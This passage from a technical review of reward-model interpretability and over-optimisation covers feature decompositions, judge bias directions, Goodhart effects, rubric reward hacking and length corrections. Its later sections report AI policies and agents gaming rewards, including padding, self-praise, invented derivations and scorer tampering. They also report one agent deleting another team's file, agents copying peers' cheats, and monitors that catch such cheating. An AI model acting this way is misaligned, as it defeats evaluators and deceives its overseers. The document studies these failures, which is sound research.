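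In most reward models, as noted earlier, the reward is a weighted sum of the final activations, also called the hidden state $h$. With weights $w$ and a constant $b$, it is $r = w \cdot h + b$. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so $h$ is a sum and the reward is one too:

$$r = \sum_k w \cdot h_k + b$$

Here $h_k$ is the output of component $k$, and $w \cdot h_k$ is its contribution. Every tool in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses this identity. Just before the last step, most models also rescale the total by a factor that differs between answers, and the contributions need the same rescaling.

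A list of components means little to a reader, so researchers often split $h$ into features instead, using a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data. Here it approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, and researchers hope that each direction will stand for one recognisable property, such as offensive language. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, then

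$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

The weight $w \cdot d_i$ is the same for every answer. The sum is approximate because the reconstruction is imperfect, so this split usually has a residual as well.

Suppose that three features account for the rewards of two answers. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Strength in A | Strength in B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
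|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked calculation | +2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Restating the question | +0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Hedging | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reward | | | | 1.5 | 2.5 |

B leads by one point. Without the contribution from restating the question, A would lead by half a point. That change in ranking would be an improvement only if the restatement was padding, and the table doesn't show whether it was.

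### Labelling features good or bad

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a reward model whose score splits exactly into contributions from individual features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, removed all the layers above it, and computed the reward as a weighted sum of feature strengths. The largest version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of them active for any one answer. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on a full-depth Llama of the same family, so using readable features did not reduce accuracy.

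GPT-4o named each feature based on passages that activated it. Zhang and colleagues then called a feature positive if its activation aligned with human preferences and negative if it opposed them. In their four main examples, the sign of the feature's weight matched this label. The match is weak evidence of validity because the model had learned its weights from human preferences.

The feature names are also less precise than they seem. The feature named for ethical considerations responds to a stock closing line that invites further questions. The one for calculations and programming responds to lines announcing a boxed final answer, which also appear in wrong solutions. The one for derogatory content responds to a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar, so its negative weight would lower the joke's score even if the user had asked for a joke.

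Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, label features by their role in reward hacking. They start from a trained policy, without access to the reward that shaped it, and train a new reward network to pick the policy's answer out of a set that also contains four answers from before training. In tests where they knew the original reward, the rank correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.89. They then split the new reward with a sparse autoencoder and compute, for each feature,

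$$H_i = \frac{\bar{c}_i^{\,\text{hacked}} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\bar{c}_i^{\,\text{hacked}}$ is the feature's average contribution on known examples of hacking, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary answers. They flag a feature if it adds reward on the hacked examples and $H_i$ is above 2.

For a policy that had learned to write long answers, this flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a policy that refused too often, it flagged 19. The flagged features' combined contribution distinguished long, hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for length alone. AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so 0.5 is guessing.

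The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples that someone has already recognised as hacking, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unforeseen hacks. It also has a selection effect, because hacked examples have high rewards by definition. Any feature that raises the reward, valid or not, will therefore tend to be stronger in them than in ordinary answers. Comparing them with good answers that earn equally high rewards would be fairer.

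A similar problem affects *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), which contrasts 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward pieces were also longer, so a feature that separates the two groups might reflect length or whether the solution was finished, rather than whether the reasoning was sound.

### A contribution is not the effect of removal

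Suppose an early layer detects an arithmetic error and a later layer turns this into a penalty of three points. The early layer adds nothing directly to the final sum, but removing it would raise the reward by three points.

Nadaf compared each component's contribution with its effect in two 64-component reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. To measure a component's effect, Nadaf ran the model on the better of two answers, replaced that component's output with its output for the worse answer, and recomputed everything after it. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects, and the rank correlation averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For one pair of answers, Skywork-Reward's last feed-forward block contributed 5.6 points, but replacing its output barely changed the reward. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward block changed the reward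 by 30.3 points.

These correlations come from only three pairs of answers per model. Nadaf's explanation, that parallel pathways compensate for a missing component, cannot apply to the last block, because only the rescaling step comes after it. Perhaps the block contributed about equally to both answers, or the replacement missed the position from which the reward is computed. The general warning does not depend on this case, because it follows from how each layer's output affects the layers after it.

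SARM partly avoids the problem because its reward is a weighted sum of its features, so deleting one changes the reward by exactly that feature's contribution. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of a safety feature, rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. Removing a passage from the answer itself, however, would change several features at once.

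The name of a direction can also be misleading. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting texts and added each to Skywork-Reward's hidden state. All six raised the reward, even though two of the concepts, confidence and hedging, are nearly opposites. The directions therefore probably share something besides the concepts they are named after. Adding the "agreement" direction raised the reward most, although the same model gave sycophantic answers lower rewards in a test with just two pairs.

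*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model whose true features are known. It shows that an autoencoder can learn a direction that perfectly matches a true feature but fail to activate it when that feature is present.

### Bias directions in an LLM judge

An LLM judge outputs its score as text, so researchers usually look for directions in its hidden state that move the score, instead of writing the score as a sum. *Inside the Unfair Judge* did this for seven kinds of cue: a claimed source, wordiness, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims of careful revision, and the author's social identity. The researchers took answers to 4,500 questions and added favourable and unfavourable versions of these cues.

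Unfavourable cues lowered the scores of all seven judges, while most of the favourable ones had little effect. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A note that most had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point.

In three open models, the researchers compared the hidden states for each answer with and without the cue. The differences lay mainly along three to five directions for each type of bias. For three of the unfavourable cues, they then added the main direction to the hidden state for an answer without the cue, and the score shifted much as it had when the cue was present. Subtracting the direction from the hidden state for an answer with the cue brought the score close to its value without the cue. Random directions of the same length had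 less than a tenth of the effect. Directions for a different bias had 40% to 50% of the effect, so the biases overlap inside the judge but are not identical.

The directions were also useful on three benchmarks that had not been used to find them. A linear classifier based on the directions predicted which answers would lose at least a point, with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

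The paper concludes that moving along these directions is enough to change the score, not that the judge normally arrives at biased scores this way. The shifts were labeled biases because the edits were supposed to leave quality unchanged, not because of anything found in the hidden states. That label is convincing for a note about other reviewers, which leaves the answer identical, but less so for an invented citation, because a judge is right to mark down a fabricated reference. Human raters confirmed that quality was unchanged only for the edits to wordiness and tone.

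### What a judge encodes and what it answers

All these methods start from something that affects the score, but a judge may also encode valid information that doesn't affect it. Laubrock studies this with the two-stage lens mentioned earlier, comparing a model's encoding of a text with its readout, the answer it gives.

To test the encoding, Laubrock trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that predict the correct answer from the hidden state. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Another was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a textbook summary. The table converts Laubrock's sensitivity scores into the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of one true and one false statement, or one human and one AI text.

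| Task and model | Probe, before post-training | Answer, before post-training | Answer, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated statements, OLMo 2 | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Negated statements, Apertus 1.5 | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| Authorship, Gemma 3 12B | at least 95% | 88% | 68% |
| Authorship, Qwen3 8B | at least 95% | 65% | 49% |

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, fixed the readout of negation but worsened that of authorship. Authorship judgements got worse in 14 of 18 comparisons across three kinds of text and six model families. In the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge authorship.

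To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. The model then ranked 94% of pairs correctly for newspaper articles and 84% for textbook summaries, compared with about half after training on random labels. For short chat messages it ranked only 34% correctly, well below chance, although a probe could still rank about 82% of those pairs correctly. The model still treated the features that marked AI writing in the news as signs of AI writing in the chats, where they indicated human writing instead.

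The two stages are not fully separate. Laubrock swapped hidden states between a model before fine-tuning and the same model after it. From the middle layers onward, the change was mostly at the positions after the text, where the model forms its answer. But in OLMo 2's earlier layers, fine-tuning had also changed how the model encoded negated statements. Copying only the statement's new states into the old model transferred up to 82% of the improvement.

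These were not judgements of answer quality, and the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters. A probe also learns from correct labels, so it can succeed whenever the information is available, even if the model may not use it. For authorship, a classifier based on word frequencies did about as well as the probes.

Still, the lens model equation splits only the information that reaches the score into proxy and residual parts. If an LLM judge encodes a factual error but its score doesn't reflect it, that information is in neither part. So even if the residual doesn't track quality, the judge may still have encoded what matters. Reweighting the two parts cannot recover the missing information, but a new readout trained on quality labels might.

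### From readable features to valid ones

Finding the mechanism behind a score does not show whether the mechanism is a fault. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a user suggesting a wrong option. In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer. But users are sometimes right, and if the same heads also carry correct suggestions, disabling them would discard useful information, as removing an "agreement" direction from a reward model did in *One Bias After Another*.

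Some methods assume from the start which part of the score tracks quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a reward model's internal information into causal and spurious factors, and gives length and style as examples of spurious factors.

With a criterion, an analyst can do better. A score's covariance with quality is the sum of its contributions' covariances with quality, so if $c_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the standard deviations of score and quality,

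$$\text{validity} = \sum_i \frac{\text{cov}(c_i, Q)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_Q}$$

For SARM, this would divide the validity of the whole score among named features, with no residual. The features' contributions can be correlated with each other, unlike the proxy and residual parts of a regression. For example, restating the question might receive a positive share only because careful answers tend to do it, and checking that would require a rewriting experiment.

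The number of features is another obstacle. If an analyst tested 65,536 worthless features at the usual 5% level, about 3,300 would look valid or harmful by chance. The analyst would also have to re-estimate the shares for each kind of answer, since a feature can track the truth in news articles but mislead in chat messages.

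## What happens to each part when a model is trained on the score

The validities $a$ and $b$ describe the audit distribution, the fixed set of answers on which an analyst tests an evaluator. When developers train a model on the score, or use the score to choose among drafts, the answers change. Either part of the score may lose its validity on these new answers, called the policy-induced distribution, even though the evaluator is the same.

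### Selecting for error

Suppose that a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score has a validity of 0.71. Best-of-N sampling then picks the highest-scoring of N answers to each of many questions. On average, the chosen answers look like this:

| Answers drafted (N) | Score | Quality | Error | Validity among the chosen answers |
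|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.41 |

Half of the gain in score is error, because an answer can get the highest score by being good or by being overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for this case, that quality's share of the gain equals its share of the variance in the score. Quality still rises with every increase in N, but validity falls because the chosen answers all have high scores, so the score distinguishes less well among them.

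Selecting answers by score raises the proxy and residual parts in proportion to their shares of the score's variance, regardless of how well each part tracks quality. For the factual evaluator with an $R_s$ of 0.6, choosing the best of 16 answers raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations, 36% of it through the proxy part and 64% through the residual. Quality rises by 0.83 standard deviations, of which the proxy part contributes 0.16 and the residual 0.67. The lens model equation therefore splits the gain in quality between the two parts, as it does the validity, provided that everything is normally distributed and the correlations from the audit still hold.

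Those correlations can reverse. In the earlier example, answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words deserve scores of 1, 4, 5, 4 and 1. On the three shortest answers, length has a validity of 0.96, so an evaluator trained on those three would learn that longer is better. A policy trained on its scores would write longer and longer answers, but on the three longest answers, the validity of length is −0.96.

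### True reward rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues needed far more quality ratings than people could supply to measure this effect, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one, whose score they called the gold reward.

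The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores mostly kept climbing. As a measure of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, which is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to the new policy's answers. For best-of-N sampling it is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 when N is 16. With $d$ for its square root, the change in gold reward closely followed

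$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the fall in quality, since it only makes quality rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They give the example of length that stops being useful, and in other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward attainable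 at a given distance, and worked much like stopping training early.

The gold reward is itself a model's score, so if the large and small models both score longer answers higher, length would count as quality. Gao and colleagues also did not split the scores, so their results don't show how much of the lost quality a list of surface features would have predicted.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) compared answers of similar length from before and after training and found that the shift towards longer answers accounted for most of the increase in reward, so a regression on length would have caught most of that increase. Training on length alone even reproduced most of the improvement in later evaluations.

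Length is not the whole explanation, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Gao's training formula still fitted the results when GPT-4's verdicts were the measure of quality. Adding a length correction changed how the win rate varied with KL divergence, but it did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. If the correction removed the effect of length, something else must have caused the remaining decline. Smaller models and policies held closer to their starting point relied more on length, which hints that stronger optimisation may shift the exploited error to features that a length regression misses.

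Developers also lack a rule for how far they can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect, and that later work often takes the reward model as given.

### Tails that a regression does not report

Quality can also fail to improve because of rare, extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus error and examines whether training with a KL penalty still improves quality. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-kt}$ for every positive $k$.

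Suppose a policy learns to occasionally make a huge error and otherwise answers as before. The table compares a heavy-tailed case, where the original policy's errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, with a light-tailed case, where the probability is $e^{-t}$.

| Size of the error | How often the new policy makes it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
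|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 answer in 100 | about 10 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 answer in 10,000 | about 10 | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same average reward with almost no KL divergence, through rarer and larger errors. The other 9,999 answers in every 10,000 are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If quality itself is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the original.

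If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the best policy's average quality without limit.

Much the same happens when a developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold, as best-of-N sampling roughly does. If the score's error is heavy-tailed, an extremely high score most likely comes from an extreme error, so as the threshold rises, the average quality of the kept answers eventually returns to that of unselected ones. Average quality can therefore rise and then fall even when error is independent of quality.

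Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original policy and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

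This is reassuring about those two models, but the test measured the tail of the whole reward, so it suggests that the error is light-tailed without proving it. The favourable theorems also require the error to be independent of quality, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say probably fails in practice.

A regression estimates the residual's variance and its correlation with quality, but neither figure describes the residual's tail. Suppose one answer in 100,000 has a residual 30 standard deviations too high. Such answers account for less than 1% of the variance, and an audit of 1,000 answers would have a 99% chance of missing them all. In best-of-100 sampling, one would appear among the candidates for about one question in a thousand. A policy that learned to produce such answers could do so on every question.

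The tail of the proxy part is easier to check than the tail of the residual. An analyst who knows the longest answer a model can write can calculate the largest proxy score that length could give it. The residual has no known limit unless the evaluator's scale has one. Plotting the largest residuals would help only if the sample contains the kinds of answers that a policy will later produce.

### Rubric scores under training

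A rubric score lies between 0 and 1, so its errors are bounded, but a policy can still raise it without writing better answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes surface exploits from deeper ones. In feature-level exploitation, a policy produces more of what correlates with high scores, such as length, politeness, formatting or agreement. In representation-level exploitation, it scores well without doing the work, for example by guessing an answer and inventing a plausible derivation. The survey attributes these exploits to evaluators compressing many aspects of quality into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same reward.

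A long enough list of surface features should catch much of the first kind but would probably miss the second. If the fabricated proof has the same length and layout as a valid one, its proxy part is the same, and the undeserved credit ends up in the residual. This is an inference from the definitions, since the survey does not test the split.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bias to the score themselves so that they could observe it. An LLM judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checked for one target feature, which earned a bonus of 0.5. The four features were particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases and self-praise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bonus separately on instruction-following and health questions.

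In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model never took up the rewarded behaviour, probably because it was rare for that kind of question. On instruction following, hacking began sooner when the rewarded feature accompanied good answers more often early in training. For the rewarded words, which were slightly more common in successful answers than in others, it began at about step 116. For self-praise, which was less common in successful answers, it began at about step 478. These few runs tentatively suggest that a policy may first exploit features that look valid, or at least harmless, in an audit.

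The self-praising model scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following benchmark, down from 31.7 before training. The model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher than the model trained without the bonus, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suggest that the hacked style may have raised its score with that judge.

They did not regress the scores on surface features. If they had, using only length, headings and bullet points, they would probably have missed self-praise. Adding self-praise as a feature might not have been enough either, because they would have had few examples from before training to estimate its weight.

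In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions without planting a bias. During training, either a weak LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) marked the answers against rubric criteria. A panel of three frontier models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. During training, this share grew from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

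Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge supplied something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the required claim. Counting words or headings cannot detect any of these mistakes, so the false credit would presumably fall into the residual, except where longer answers receive more of it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not run the regression that would test this.

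A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics themselves left things out. The panel compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with answers from the model before training. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These are the average changes in its ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

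| Dimension | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% went to correctness checks and things it should avoid. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Answers that met more of the "contain" criteria tended to be longer, so a length regression would probably have caught part of the gain in score. But subtracting all of that part would also have removed credit for a real improvement in completeness. The evidence is correlational, each set-up had only one training run, and the panel may miss the same problems as the judges it was checking.

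Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside evaluator. At intervals during training, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. A shrinking gap means the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training reward was still rising. The signal can help in deciding when to stop training, but it doesn't identify which part of the score the policy is exploiting.

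*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports similar hacking on medical and science rubrics, again checked with a stronger judge. To counter it, the paper leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot rely on the same ones every time. This method needs no list of suspect features, which is an advantage if the exploited error lies in the residual.

### Cheating by agents

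AI agents act on files and software as well as writing answers, so they have more ways to earn a score they don't deserve. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

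Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimates are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. The rates measure how often finished models cheat, so they don't show how much of the cheating came from training on a flawed reward.

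Agents can also learn to cheat from each other, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 34% among those that had seen a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An exploit too rare to appear in an audit could therefore become common once one agent finds it.

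A list of surface features is unlikely to catch such behaviour, because a cheating run can end with the same passed tests and tidy report as an honest one, though none of these studies tested such a list. To detect cheating in its own evaluations, the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model that reads an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how often it misses cheating by using examples that people had identified. The institute treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

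## Training on a score with the proxy part removed

When a policy learns to raise its score just by writing longer answers, developers often remove length's contribution from the score and train again. The corrected score favors different answers, so retraining also changes the policy in other ways, and its answers may get worse.

### Subtracting length from the reward

The simplest correction is a fixed charge per token:

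$$R' = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$ by hand instead of estimating it from a regression. If $\lambda$ is 4, a 300-token answer loses four more points than a 200-token answer.

A length penalty can easily be too large. Park and colleagues (2024) added an equivalent penalty to direct training on preference pairs, and Lamparth and colleagues re-examined the Park results. On a summarisation task, at one setting of the KL penalty, the policy's summaries beat the dataset's preferred summaries about 56% of the time without the length penalty and about 45% with it. At other KL settings, the differences were within the margin of error.

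Post-hoc calibration, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates the effect of length by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length, then subtracts the curve's value from each score. This removes nonlinear effects of length as well as linear ones. The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length, which in the lens model equation means that the proxy part has zero validity.

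The original study reported that accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained on the calibrated rewards had length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained on the original rewards.

### Separating the score inside the reward model

ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs whose sum has to fit human preferences. It pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, then discards the length output. At the same answer length, policies trained on the remaining output scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward.

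Two later groups did not find this advantage, though neither test is conclusive. Bu and colleagues (2025) compared policies at the same training step instead of the same answer length. Kim and colleagues' (2026) ODIN policy ended up worse than its starting point, so the training may have failed. Bu and colleagues also tried keeping the length output and letting its weight depend on the question. The resulting policy gave shorter answers than the uncorrected one. An LLM judge preferred it in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 28%, with the rest tied.

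Unlike ODIN, CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not require the developer to name the unwanted feature. It divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into "causal" and "non-causal" factors and computes the reward from the causal ones alone. A second predictor learns to recover the human preference from the non-causal factors, and training changes the representation to make that predictor fail. A third component learns to rebuild the original representation from both sets of factors, which penalizes the loss of information. On mathematics and dialogue tasks, policies trained with CausalRM outperformed those trained with competing reward models.

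This procedure sorts information by whether it predicts the preference labels. If raters like padding, padding predicts their choices, so training will move it from the non-causal factors to the causal ones. CausalRM can therefore remove accidental associations, but it cannot separate quality from a bias that the raters share.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the part of the score that depends on the question. They reason that a relevant answer carries enough information to reconstruct the question, whereas flattery and filler could appear in an answer to any question. They trained a decoder to predict a question's representation from an answer's, using four answers per question so that their individual quirks would average out. The reward model then learns to give lower rewards to answers with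 larger reconstruction errors.

The decoder ranked an original answer above a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it ranked preferred answers above rejected ones only about half the time, which is chance. Still, adding its error to the training of a nine-billion-parameter reward model raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. A signal that doesn't track quality can improve a score if it correlates with the score's errors, because subtracting it removes error without removing the part of the score that tracks quality.

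The signal is wrong for harmful requests, where the best answer is often a refusal that says little about the question, so Lu and colleagues switch it off when the preferred answer looks much less relevant than the rejected one.

### Separate terms for sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to subtract than length because agreeing with the user is often correct. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, pair each question with two opposing sets of evidence and with three levels of pressure, such as a user who claims to be an expert. They also record the model's answer to each question and set of evidence without any pressure. A language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares new answers with this baseline. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

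| Term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Rises if the answer does not contradict the baseline |
| Context fidelity | Rises if the answer implies the baseline |
| Position consistency | Rises if the answer follows evidence that contradicts the user |
| Agreement | Falls if the answer hedges or implies the user's opinion |
| Factual correctness | Rises if the answer implies the baseline, in mathematics and physics only |

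The formulas for context fidelity and factual correctness are identical, so the fifth term only gives the second more weight on factual questions. The agreement term also lowers the reward when the evidence supports the user, although the other terms may offset this.

Training reduced sycophancy in all five models tested. Much of the evidence comes from metrics that use the same language-inference model as the reward, so a policy could have improved on them by exploiting that model's errors. Better evidence comes from SycophancyEval, an outside benchmark, where the tendency to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user fell by up to 17 points.

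In early runs, the policy learned another way to score well, by shortening its answers to hedging replies that averaged fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. Mohsin and colleagues prevented this by first training the model on its pressure-free answers and by using a stronger KL penalty.

### Letting quality set the direction

Many training methods draw several answers to each question and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

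Adding length to the reward can therefore affect answers whose own rewards do not change. Suppose four answers have rewards of 6.0, 5.2, 4.8 and 4.0, with an average of 5.0. If the last answer earns a one-point bonus for brevity, the average rises to 5.25. The second answer is now below average, so its advantage turns negative and training discourages it. Weng and colleagues found that GR³, a method that builds length into the reward, reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages when rewards were finely graded, but only 0.3% when they were simply high or low.

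Their own method, QGLAS, computes the advantage $A_i$ from the quality reward first and adds length afterwards:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g\,h_i$$

The bonus $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1. It is positive only for answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average such answer. The strength $\lambda_g$ is greater when the good answers have similar rewards, so brevity matters most when those answers differ little in quality. Because the bonus is never negative and applies only to answers with positive advantages, it cannot change the sign of an advantage.

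The table gives average scores on three benchmarks for two models, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 (3,792) | 43.0 (6,571) |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 (4,207) | 60.3 (7,199) |
| GR³ | 29.2 (2,824) | 55.1 (4,780) |
| QGLAS | 32.3 (2,845) | 60.0 (4,904) |

QGLAS cut answer length by about a third with almost no loss in average score. But its "quality" is whatever the reward model rewards, including any proxies. On IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark, GLM's score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with the quality reward alone and to 39.0 with QGLAS. The gains all came from the other two benchmarks, dialogue and creative writing, where an LLM judge scores the answers.

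### Four possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues provide a general account of what can go wrong when a developer removes one feature. They start from the split described earlier, fitted on the audit distribution:

$$R = g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \dots + g_K\phi_K + R_\perp$$

Each $\phi$ is a feature, such as length or confidence, each $g$ is its weight in the regression, and $R_\perp$ is the residual. To remove the first feature, the developer subtracts its term:

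$$R' = R - g_1\phi_1$$

If the developer repeats the regression on the same answers, the first feature's weight will be exactly zero and the other weights will be unchanged, so the correction will always appear to have worked.

A policy trained on $R'$ writes different answers, and its quality may go up or down. Other spurious features, which have no bearing on quality once the remaining features are held fixed, may also become more or less common. Compared with a policy trained on the original reward, there are four main outcomes:

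| | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality rises** | Success | Contaminated success |
| **Quality falls** | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Bias substitution also includes cases where another feature shifts but quality stays the same. If neither changes, the correction has had no effect that matters here.

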